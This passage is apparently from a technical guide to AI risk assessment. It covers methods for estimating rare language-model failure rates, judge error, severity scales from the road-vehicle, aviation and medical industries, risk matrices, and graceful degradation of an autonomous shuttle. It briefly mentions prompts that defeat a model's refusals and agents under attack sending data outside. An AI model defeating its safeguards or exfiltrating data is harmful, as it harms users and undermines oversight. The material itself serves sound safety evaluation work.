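The estimated failure rate for a request can change greatly when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of the request with the 5-in-a-trillion estimate raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer who has measured a tiny failure rate for one wording still has to find out how the rate varies across the wordings people use.

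### A worked example: comparing secrets

A program that checks a secret token, such as a password, should take the same time whether the guess is nearly right or completely wrong. An ordinary equality test may stop at the first wrong character, so its running time can reveal how much of a guess is correct. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a version of the open model Qwen3-8B to use a constant-time comparison instead. The model fails when it writes the ordinary test anyway. Usually, neither the original model nor the trained version fails in 2,000 attempts, so a developer can't tell from those attempts whether the training helped.

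ALE uses the difference between the two versions, or checkpoints. If training made a token less likely, reversing that change makes it more likely, and repeating the reversal makes it more likely still. A number α gives the position on this path, with −1 for the trained version, 0 for the original, and positive values for points beyond the original. If the odds of the insecure choice are 1 to 40,000 in the trained version and 1 to 10,000 in the original, each further step multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 2,500 at α = 1 and 1 to 625 at α = 2.

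The method then has three stages:

1. Generate some code at many values of α, without checking it for failures. From the token probabilities alone, estimate where failures are common but their rate is still rising steadily.
2. Generate a single batch of 1,024 completions at that value and label each one as secure or insecure.
3. Use the insecure ones to estimate the failure rates at α = 0 and α = −1.

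In the example, the program chose α = 4.5, where 124 of the 1,024 completions were insecure, a rate of 12.1 percent. To extrapolate back from there, ALE needs to know how steeply the failure rate changes. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the insecure completions, so its slope on a logarithmic scale, s, is an average over those completions:

s = average over failures of (rate at which log p(completion) rises with α)

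The token probabilities provide this rate for each completion, so one batch is enough. The failure rate at another position β is then:

P(β) = P(4.5) × e^(s(β − 4.5))

If failures become four times as common with each step, as in the odds above, going back 4.5 steps to the original model divides the rate by 512, giving an estimate of 0.024 percent. Going back 5.5 steps to the trained version divides it by 2,048, giving 0.006 percent. A small error in the slope affects the estimate more as the number of steps grows. If the true factor is 4.5 per step, the estimate for the trained version is almost twice the true rate.

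ALE makes a second estimate by reweighting the same 124 failures with importance sampling. This estimate does not assume a steady slope, so a large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions and 12 for whole functions. The estimate was within a factor of three of the count in 37 cases, including rates of a few in 100,000. Some of the discrepancy comes from the counts, since a count of five failures is uncertain by a factor of two or three. The comparison included only rates with at least five counted failures, so it does not test the estimates for rarer failures.

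The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of α. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the batch one step further along the path, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. Failures were more common there, but their rate had begun to level off.

### Failures that the altered model never writes

If the altered copy fails in only some of the ways the original model does, reweighting misses the rest, just as the bell curve centred on one failure region missed the other.

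This happened with some of the whole functions. In one case, none of the insecure programs in the direct count appeared in the batch from the altered model. Reweighting gave an estimate about 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31 percent too high. In another case, the batch contained nearly all the relevant programs, and reweighting was 32 percent too high while extrapolation was five times too high. Neither estimate is always safer, and an auditor can't tell which case applies without the direct count that these estimates are meant to replace.

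Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent such gaps while building the altered model. They adjust it in small, repeated steps to make the failure more common, and penalise changes that concentrate on a few ways of failing. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs needs no initial examples of the failure, but it does need a measurable signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely.

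Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation used to build the altered model. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95 percent of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not to confirm that a repair has halved the failure rate. They also acknowledge that their penalty can't recover a type of failure that the signal misses entirely.

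### Estimating from the answers alone

All the importance-sampling methods above need access to the model's token probabilities, and some also need its weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses only the model's answers. It estimates the probability of rare prompts by subset simulation, which multiplies the conditional probabilities of successively more extreme events.

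They applied the method to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing time. A separate small model turned random numbers into 40-token prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers exceeded 878 tokens. The program varied the prompts behind those answers and kept the longest tenth of the results, which exceeded 1,719 tokens. It then repeated the step, and the longest tenth exceeded 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

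The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four set-ups where Eshra and colleagues compared them. But the figure of 1 in 3,000 applies to random strings of tokens, so it doesn't measure how often Claude runs on when people ask it questions. Using a different small model to create the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method also needs a score that shows when an answer is close to failing. Length works for answers that run on, but an insecure comparison is either present or absent, which gives no such score.

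### When the judge errs more often than the model

Every method depends on a person, a program or another language model to judge which answers are failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, direct sampling gives a failure rate about a hundred times too high. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct this bias.

Reweighting can make a single false alarm even more damaging. In the earlier example, the altered copy gives the bad answer 20 percent of the time and other answers 80 percent of the time, while the original almost always gives other answers. A harmless answer therefore has a weight of about 1/0.8 = 1.25, against 0.0005 for a real failure, so wrongly flagging one harmless answer adds as much to the estimate as about 2,500 real failures. If the judge makes one such mistake among the 500 answers, the estimate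 rises from 0.0001 to 0.0026.

Even an automatic test can measure the wrong thing. One function Reichherzer and colleagues studied had to load a file without running malicious code hidden in it. For two of the rarest failure rates, direct sampling found 13 failures in 150,000 completions. None of the 13 showed the dangerous behaviour, since all used the safe loading command and failed the test only because they mishandled an error message. ALE's estimate for one of these rates was within 14 percent of the count, but both the estimate and the count measured how often code failed the test, rather than how often it was unsafe.

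A similar doubt applies to the table of harmful answers, because a single false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 on average would raise at least one false alarm for 63 percent of requests. The judge must have raised fewer false alarms on Olmo-3-7B, where only 17.9 percent of requests had any flagged answer. If its false alarms are spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. It may have wrongly flagged more answers from models whose refusals are less clear.

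As with automated audits, people can remove most false alarms by reading the flagged answers, and here they should start with the answers that have the largest weights. Missed failures usually matter less, since a judge that misses a random tenth of them makes the estimate only 10 percent too low. They matter more if the judge misses a whole kind of failure, because reading the flagged answers will not reveal it.

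### From short answers to long agent runs

| Work | What is rare | Access needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Repeated answers or token probabilities | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | Weights | Models with one to four layers |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Weights | Five open models |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Outputs | Token probabilities of two checkpoints | Qwen3-8B |
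| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | Weights | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Answers only | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

A company can apply any of these methods to its own models, but an outside auditor often has access only to a model's answers. None of the studies of rare outputs used a leading commercial model. The mathematics of reweighting is the same for a model of any size, but the quality of the altered copy depends on size, and a larger model may fail in more ways that the copy does not reproduce. Tests on small models can show that a method works, but the failure rates they find should not be used to estimate those of a larger model.

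Rare failures are harder to estimate for agents. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has a chance of about one in 1,000. A tester therefore has to estimate the rate for whole runs, but the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original and altered models differ by 1 percent at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 2.7 over 100 tokens and a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues limited their short expressions to 48 tokens, and Angell and colleagues studied single answers rather than conversations.

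It may be easier to estimate the rate of a single step that the failure requires. For example, an agent can't delete a database without issuing a delete command, and Yang and colleagues suggest using such a step as the signal that guides their search. The probability of the step is an upper limit on the probability of the failure. This limit is well above the failure's probability if most delete commands are legitimate, but a tester can recognise the command reliably without needing a judge to interpret the whole run.

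## How is the severity of a failure judged and combined with its likelihood?

A failure rate counts failures without regard to the harm each one does. To judge the harm, analysts follow a wrong output outwards until it reaches somebody. For the shuttle, the steps are:

1. Wrong output: the detector reports a clear road although a pedestrian is in the path.
2. System behaviour: the braking program leaves the brakes off.
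3. Hazardous situation: the shuttle is now too close to stop before it reaches her.
4. People exposed: the pedestrian, anyone walking with her, and standing passengers if the shuttle brakes late and hard.
5. Chance of avoiding harm: she may notice the shuttle and step back.
6. Resulting harm: anything from a bruise to death, depending mainly on the speed of impact.

Only the first step is a fact about the model. Suppose another company uses the same detector, with the same weights, in an app that finds people in holiday photographs. If it misses the same woman there, the owner has to scroll to find a picture that the search left out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. A severity rating therefore means little unless the product is specified.

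### Three industries' scales

Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how well an average driver could avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest to avoid. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) combines the ratings by adding their numbers. A sum of 10 leads to automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, which carries the strictest requirements, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 lead to C, B and A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, leads to no ASIL.

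A missed pedestrian would probably score S3, E4 and C3, which makes ASIL D. Braking for a reflection and making a standing passenger fall might score S1, E4 and C3, which makes ASIL B. The detector's failure rate does not affect either rating, so a better detector would have the same ASIL. Analysts rate the system as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), and the resulting level determines how rigorous the development must be.

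Two of the three ratings, controllability and exposure, cause difficulty for a driverless vehicle. Controllability assumes a driver, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls it potentially problematic where there is none. A low exposure rating can leave a deadly event without an ASIL, since S3, E1 and C2 add up to only 6. In *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024), some emergency-manoeuvre scenarios received no ASIL because they are so rare, although such manoeuvres are meant for rare events.

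Civil aviation ties severity directly to a rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions into five classes, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the average probability per flight hour that each may have:

| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
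| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

To get the last figure, the International Federation of Airworthiness starts with a target of one system-caused accident per 10 million hours and divides it equally among the 100 failure conditions that it assumes could cause such an accident on a large aircraft. The 100 is a round number, and an aircraft with more such conditions would need a stricter limit for each.

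A single death puts an event in the top class of the road-vehicle scale, but the death of one passenger would usually count as hazardous on the aviation scale, one class below the top. The road-vehicle scale has no higher class for a crash that kills thirty people.

Under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, the manufacturer defines its own levels of severity and probability and decides beforehand which combinations it will accept. Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. As an illustration, suppose a skin-cancer classifier labels 1 in 100 melanomas as benign, the patients go home, and the delay worsens the outcome for 1 in 5 of them. The probability of harm is then 1 in 500 per melanoma. The split is useful because engineers can measure the first probability, while the second is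 a question for doctors. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the standard still requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and take them into account.

### From impact speed to injury

For collisions, engineers can replace a severity class with a probability taken from crash records. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian. They fitted a curve for each of three degrees of injury. With the other factors at their average values, the probability of a serious or fatal injury at v kilometres an hour is:

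P = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091(v − 42.79)))

The probability reaches 10 percent at 24 km/h, a common benchmark for a safe impact speed. The shuttle's 8 metres a second is 28.8 km/h, and their formulas give these risks:

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 metres a second | 38% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 4 metres a second | 16% | 5% | 0.1% |

A late detection can therefore still greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. If the shuttle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 8 metres to stop. With only 6 metres left, it will hit the pedestrian, but braking slows it to 4 metres per second and cuts her risk of serious injury by about two-thirds. A test that records only whether the shuttle stopped in time would count this simply as a failure.

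The averages also don't show how risk varies with age. For an 80-year-old, the same formula gives a 34 percent risk of serious injury at the shuttle's full speed. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, so the curve does not cover the children whom detectors miss most often. Their sample also included no shuttles. Taller fronts made serious injuries more likely, especially at higher speeds, and a shuttle's flat front may be more dangerous than any in the sample.

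### Why accuracy hides harm

Suppose two detectors each make 10 errors on the same test. Detector A misses 1 pedestrian and raises 9 false alarms, while detector B misses 9 and raises 1. Their accuracy is identical. If a miss costs 100 units of harm and a false alarm costs 1, the totals are:

A: 1 × 100 + 9 × 1 = 109

B: 9 × 100 + 1 × 1 = 901

The choice of 100, which looks arbitrary, hardly matters here because A is better whenever a miss costs more than a false alarm. It can matter more with other error counts. A detector with no misses and 200 false alarms has a total cost of 200, so it is worse than A when a miss costs 100 but better when a miss costs more than 191. Builders should therefore check whether the ranking changes over a range of costs.

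The relative severity of the two errors also determines when the shuttle should brake. Suppose missing a person is 100 times as bad as braking for no one. If the detector gives a probability p that someone is ahead, braking has the lower expected harm when 100p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds 1/101, about 1 percent. A threshold of 50 percent would be right only if both errors were equally bad. The calculation requires calibrated probabilities and a realistic estimate of the harm from false alarms, each of which may throw a standing passenger to the floor.

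### The shuttle's hourly hazard rate

The builders can now multiply the likelihoods of the steps in the chain. They count a miss whenever the detector stops detecting a pedestrian during an approach, and most misses are too brief to matter. All the values are illustrative except the last, which comes from the injury curve.

| Step | Value | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the path per hour | 10 | An average counted on the route |
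| Chance that the detector misses one | At most 1 in 1,000 | A 95 percent upper limit from 3,000 clear encounters |
| Chance that the miss lasts too long for the shuttle to stop | 5% | A guess |
| Chance that the pedestrian does not get out of the way | 50% | A guess |
| Chance of serious injury or death at 8 metres a second | 15% | An estimate from US crashes with other vehicles |

The first three lines give the rate of hazardous events:

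10 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is at most 5 hazardous events in 10,000 hours, or one in 2,000 hours. This limit holds only if no more than 5 percent of misses last too long. The road test could not supply that figure because the detector missed nobody, so there were no misses to time. The builders might obtain it from simulation or recorded video. Without it, they have to assume that every miss lasts too long, which raises the limit to one hazardous event in 100 hours.

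Including the last two lines gives about one serious injury in 27,000 hours. Replacing 15 percent with the 0.7 percent risk of death gives roughly 1.7 deaths per million hours, about 17 times the rate aviation allows for a failure condition classed as hazardous. The true rate may be far lower, since the miss probability is an upper limit, but the builders have no evidence yet that the rate is lower.

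The calculation also works backwards. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing driving automation, turns an acceptable rate into a limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour in a given scenario. If the town accepts one hazardous event in 100,000 hours, the shuttle can have at most one hazardous event in a million encounters. With the 5 percent guess, the detector can miss at most 1 pedestrian in 50,000. Demonstrating that would take about 150,000 encounters without a miss, or 15,000 hours of driving.

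### What identical copies add

A town with 1,000 shuttles would expect 1,000 times as many hazardous events as a town with one. This average doesn't depend on whether the shuttles fail independently, but the number of failures on the worst day does. Suppose each shuttle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one shuttle fails each day, and ten or more fail on only about one day in ten million. If all the failures have a single cause, such as the first heavy snow, no shuttle fails on 999 days out of 1,000 and every shuttle fails on the other. A thousand collisions at once would overwhelm an ambulance service that can handle one a day.

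Copies of a learned model are prone to such common-cause failures because they share every weight. A faulty update reaches all of them, and so does a prompt that defeats a language model's refusals. (A repair reaches all of them too, so a fleet can improve faster than a thousand human drivers.)

Many copies of a system can also cause harm together when none of them has made an error. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, list "correlation" among the ways in which risks spread. Correlated decisions across many users or instances can do damage that tests of a single unit may not detect. If 1,000 shuttles all avoid a traffic jam by turning into the same side street, each has chosen sensibly, but together they block a fire engine. Severity scales that rate one event at a time miss this kind of harm, so analysts need a separate row for the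 whole fleet.

### Harm tiers for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can be used in many products, so the severity of its failures can't be judged from any single one. Researchers have therefore tried to define severity scales broad enough for any use. Khlaaf's scale has four categories. The top one includes death and irreversible environmental damage. The second includes manipulation or discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm, as well as consequential errors that affect many people.

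Wisakanto and colleagues borrow probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aerospace, where analysts trace sequences of events that lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each is. In their method, assessors start from an aspect of the AI system, such as its reasoning or its access to tools, and work out how it could lead to harm. The harm might come from competence, such as reasoning well enough to devise a new kind of scam, or from incompetence, such as mismanaging a power plant through flawed reasoning. The assessors then place each scenario in one of six severity levels and in a likelihood band, usually a factor of ten wide, and use a table to convert the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

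The severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. These thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, and so on) and rounding, to reflect how harm can cascade through society. The levels also have equivalent thresholds in money and lost jobs, but some of these appear to be wrong. Most of the lower levels equate one death with $10 million, but level 4 equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, a tenth of what that rate implies. Level 5 begins at 15,000 people out of work for a year, although level 4 begins at 12 million. An assessor who relied on the money or job figures could assign a scenario to the wrong level.

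Saeri and colleagues instead had 272 experts divide their probability for each of 24 AI risks among five levels of severity, in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the risks, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10 percent if organisations added no further safeguards. The average was highest, at 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

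These figures depend on how the scale equates different harms. Its top level treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. That is a hundredth of the usual rate in Wisakanto and colleagues' table, so a costly event that kills no one can reach the top level quite easily. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent and that the numbers summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The ratings also concern AI as a whole, so a developer cannot use them as the severity of a fault in one model.

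A third approach breaks a scenario into smaller quantities that experts may find easier to estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each quantity, such as the size of a ransom in a cyberattack. They work alone at first, giving a best guess and a range, then discuss the results and revise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that experts' estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers or the impact than for probabilities. That may be partly because probabilities, unlike sums of money, cannot exceed 1. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower.

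*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibrating such estimates against actual outcomes as a key unresolved challenge and adds that groups of human experts diverge from one another.

### How far do assessors agree?

Raters agree most when the scale describes visible actions. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three language models rated the severity of what agents had done under attack. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But all three underrated the worst cases, in which an agent sent data outside and a later step made the damage worse. The correct rating was level 6, and every model gave level 4 every time. The models had rated the worst single action and did not account for how the actions combined.

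People agree much less when they have to predict harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three raters assessed a model's answers about mental health. Only about 19 percent of the variation in their severity ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The raters disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and their disagreements came from different clinical frameworks, so more careful rating would probably not have removed them.

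Other results fall between these. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people coded 150 incidents involving children and agreed acceptably on the kind of harm, but only moderately on which cases to flag as worst. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), when annotators disagreed about how harmful an output was, their ratings usually differed by one level. How much one level matters depends on the scale. On Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, one level higher means between 20 and about 140 times as many deaths.

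Language models cannot yet reliably replace trained analysts on the road-vehicle scales either. *SAFARI* (2026) compared 18 model set-ups with a short list of fixed rules, one of which assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules beat 12 of the 18 set-ups on severity, but only 5 on the final ASIL.

### Risk matrices and their critics

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis and cells coloured from green to red. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 faults in the practice and recommends replacing it with fully quantitative methods. Several of these faults also affect risk priority numbers.

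Wisakanto and colleagues' table illustrates range compression. Severity level 5 covers everything from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, and each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ more than a thousandfold in expected deaths. The table can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 90 percent chance of 19 deaths (about 17 expected deaths) has risk level 4, while a 1 percent chance of 20 deaths (0.2 expected deaths) has risk level 5.

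Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects that the colours in a risk matrix hide a value judgement. How much a risk matters depends partly on how bad the decision-maker thinks each outcome would be, but someone else has often coloured the cells. Wall would instead have experts help build a quantitative model. For earthquake damage, for example, geologists can supply the frequencies.

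That choice of example helps the defenders of matrices, because builders of a new AI system have no comparable records. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that matrices give rankings some consistency and promote discussion, which may be more useful than the rating itself. He accepts the advice of Tony Cox, a leading critic, to use them cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* offers the defenders limited support. In its experiments with 2,699 people, a matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text, but people understood it better when the labels showed that the steps grew geometrically.

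The shuttle's builders have numbers for most steps and gain nothing by converting them into the colours of a risk matrix. A matrix is easier to defend for a first sorting of scenarios that nobody can yet quantify, provided each cell includes its ranges and the reasons behind them.

### Expected harm and the catastrophic tail

The quantitative alternative is usually expected harm, which multiplies each outcome's probability by its severity and adds up the results. It works well for frequent failures, where the average soon becomes visible, but has two weaknesses for rare catastrophes.

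First, the total expected harm may depend almost entirely on a probability nobody has measured. Suppose a model causes 1,000 small failures a year at $1,000 each, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The small failures contribute $1 million to the expected annual harm and the disaster contributes $10 million, so preventing the disaster takes priority. If the chance is really 1 in a million, the disaster contributes only $100,000 and the small failures take priority. No feasible test could distinguish between these two probabilities.

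The second is that expected harm treats one certain death as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. Many people would consider the chance of a million deaths worse, because a society may not recover from losing that many people. A defender of expected harm can reply that the fault lies in the measure of severity, and that the analyst should assign a million deaths a higher severity if they are more than a million times as bad as one.

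Wall's approach allows for this because the decision-maker supplies the values, but people's own values may have the opposite effect. In the studies he cites, how bad a loss feels is proportional to its size raised to a power of 0.5 to 0.8. With a power of 0.7, a loss a million times larger feels only about 16,000 times worse. A regulator who adopted this curve would give catastrophes less weight than they get from multiplying likelihood by the size of the loss.

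Aviation rules instead limit the probability of a catastrophe, whatever the expected harm. Checking that an aircraft meets the limit also requires a probability estimate, and one in a billion is too low to verify by testing. The FAA therefore adds that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and that a calculation alone is generally insufficient evidence. Aircraft engineers can at least combine the known failure rates of separate parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI system does not divide into such parts, so they use broad probability bands. Some AI developers do not estimate the probability at all and base their release rules on a model's capabilities.

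Expected harm is still the better guide for choosing between two repairs to the shuttle's detector. Builders should report the probability of irreversible outcomes as a range, separately from the total expected harm, so that a reduction in small failures cannot appear to offset a greater chance of disaster.

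## How is a system designed to degrade gracefully?

Repairs make the shuttle's failures rarer but cannot rule them out, and a lens can get dirty on any day. The builders must therefore decide in advance what the shuttle should do when part of it stops working. A system degrades gracefully if, when faults occur, it loses some functions in a planned way but keeps its critical properties.

The plan starts with a ranking of the shuttle's functions. Stopping in time for pedestrians comes first, followed by keeping standing passengers on their feet, reaching a place where people can get off, and running on time. For each fault, the builders work down the ranking and ask what the shuttle can still do. Suppose it has the camera and a radar that reliably detects people up to 10 metres ahead. (All the shuttle's numbers are illustrative.) The builders might define four modes:

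| Mode | Begins when | What the shuttle may do | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Both sensors pass their checks | Drive at up to 8 metres a second | Either sensor fails |
| Camera lost | The camera fails | Finish the trip at up to 6 metres a second | An operator confirms that the camera works, or the radar fails too |
| Radar lost | The radar fails | Finish the trip at up to 8 metres a second | A technician has tested the radar, or the camera fails too |
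| Halt | Both sensors fail | Brake at once | A technician has tested both |

With only one sensor left, the shuttle finishes its trip but does not start another, because a second failure would leave it with no working sensors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines controlled by learned models, asks designers to give each degraded mode an explicit boundary instead of treating it as normal operation with worse performance. The limit of 6 metres a second therefore applies even when the road looks empty and the shuttle is late.

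A fail-safe system reacts to a fault by moving to a safe state, usually by ending its service. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the brakes engage if a hose bursts. A fail-operational system continues its full service after a fault, usually because a spare part takes over. Aircraft flight controls need this because they can't be switched off safely in mid-air. In degraded operation, a system continues with fewer functions or tighter limits.

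The shuttle's halt is fail-safe, and finishing the trip slowly is degraded operation. But even the halt needs working brakes and enough power to control them, so those parts have to be fail-operational for the few seconds it takes to stop.

### Weaker specifications in order

A specification that covers one broken sensor may not cover two. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) describe the same problem in computer networks. A fault-tolerant system behaves correctly only within its failure model, which typically limits how many parts can fail at once, but in practice failures sometimes exceed that limit. Zhou and colleagues propose graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance, in which designers also specify meaningful behaviour for a system beyond its limit.

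An older method, from *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991), orders such specifications by strength. It starts with a set of constraints that a program tries to satisfy. When the program satisfies all of them, it meets its preferred specification. If its environment allows it to satisfy only a weaker set, a weaker specification applies, which also permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". For example, a queue should return its oldest item, but if another program has locked that item, it may return the oldest unlocked one.

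Herlihy and Wing call the structure a relaxation lattice. Unlike a simple list, it has some members with no order between them. If the shuttle's two constraints are "the camera works" and "the radar works", the set containing both is at the top and the empty set is at the bottom. The two sets with one constraint each lie between them, and neither is stronger than the other. The builders therefore have to write a separate specification for each, as in the table. The critical property has to appear in all four specifications.

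A learned model can also perform badly when every part works, because the input is unlike anything in its training data. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) defines graceful degradation for this case as designing the model to lose as little performance as possible when the data move away from the training distribution.

Dymond divides the methods into passive ones, in which the model copes without further input, and active ones, in which someone updates or retrains it. One of his examples is a drone that surveys a coastline after a tsunami. If the drone meets a scene outside its training, it could respond passively by telling the operator that it is uncertain and recommending that a person catalogue the area. Another passive response would be to report that land is flooded without naming the type of land underneath. In the active approach, an operator would label the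 unfamiliar images and the model would learn from them.

Dymond's definition is too weak for the shuttle. A detector whose accuracy falls smoothly from 99 to 90 percent in fog degrades gracefully by that definition, but the shuttle may no longer stop in time. The builders need to set a minimum level of performance and make the shuttle change mode before the detector reaches it. Passive methods suit this purpose better during a trip, because any retraining produces a model that the old tests do not cover.

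### Declining to answer

The simplest passive method is abstention, in which a classifier gives no answer when it is too uncertain. Chow's rule, from 1970, determines when it should do so. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and a rejection cost c. If the most likely class has probability p, an answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Rejecting is cheaper when:

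1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c

If a rejection is weighted one fifth as heavily as an error, c is 0.2 and the classifier outputs a prediction only when p is above 80 percent.

The rule is optimal if p is the true probability. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that this probability can be hard to estimate, especially with deep networks. They avoid estimating it, because the rule depends only on which side of a threshold it falls. For a choice between "person" and "no person" with c = 0.2, they would train one classifier to report a person only when the probability of a person exceeds 80 percent, and another to do so whenever it exceeds 20 percent. The system gives the classifiers' answer if they agree and rejects the input if they don't.

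Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general version: find the answer with the lowest expected loss, and reject if even that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose again that missing a pedestrian costs 100 and braking for nobody costs 1, and let slowing down, the shuttle's form of rejection, cost 0.2. If p is now the probability that someone is ahead, driving on has an expected loss of 100p and braking has one of 1 − p. The cheapest actions are:

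| Probability that someone is ahead | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 percent | Drive on |
| 0.2 to 80 percent | Slow down |
| Above 80 percent | Brake |

When the shuttle could only brake or drive on, the threshold was about 1 percent. The new table is reasonable only if slowing down has a loss of 0.2 whether or not someone is there, so the shuttle must still be able to stop after getting a clearer look. If the detector gives a 70 percent chance of a person 5 metres ahead, the shuttle should brake.

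### How much does abstention cost?

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. A stricter confidence threshold lowers the error rate among those answers but also lowers coverage. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user choose a maximum error rate rather than a penalty for rejection, which they consider hard to set for a car's autopilot. Their program sorts a set of labelled examples by the model's confidence and searches for a threshold that accepts as many examples as possible while keeping an upper confidence limit on the error rate below the user's maximum.

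They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's validation accuracy was 93.54 percent when it classified every photograph.

| Target error rate | Error rate on accepted test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

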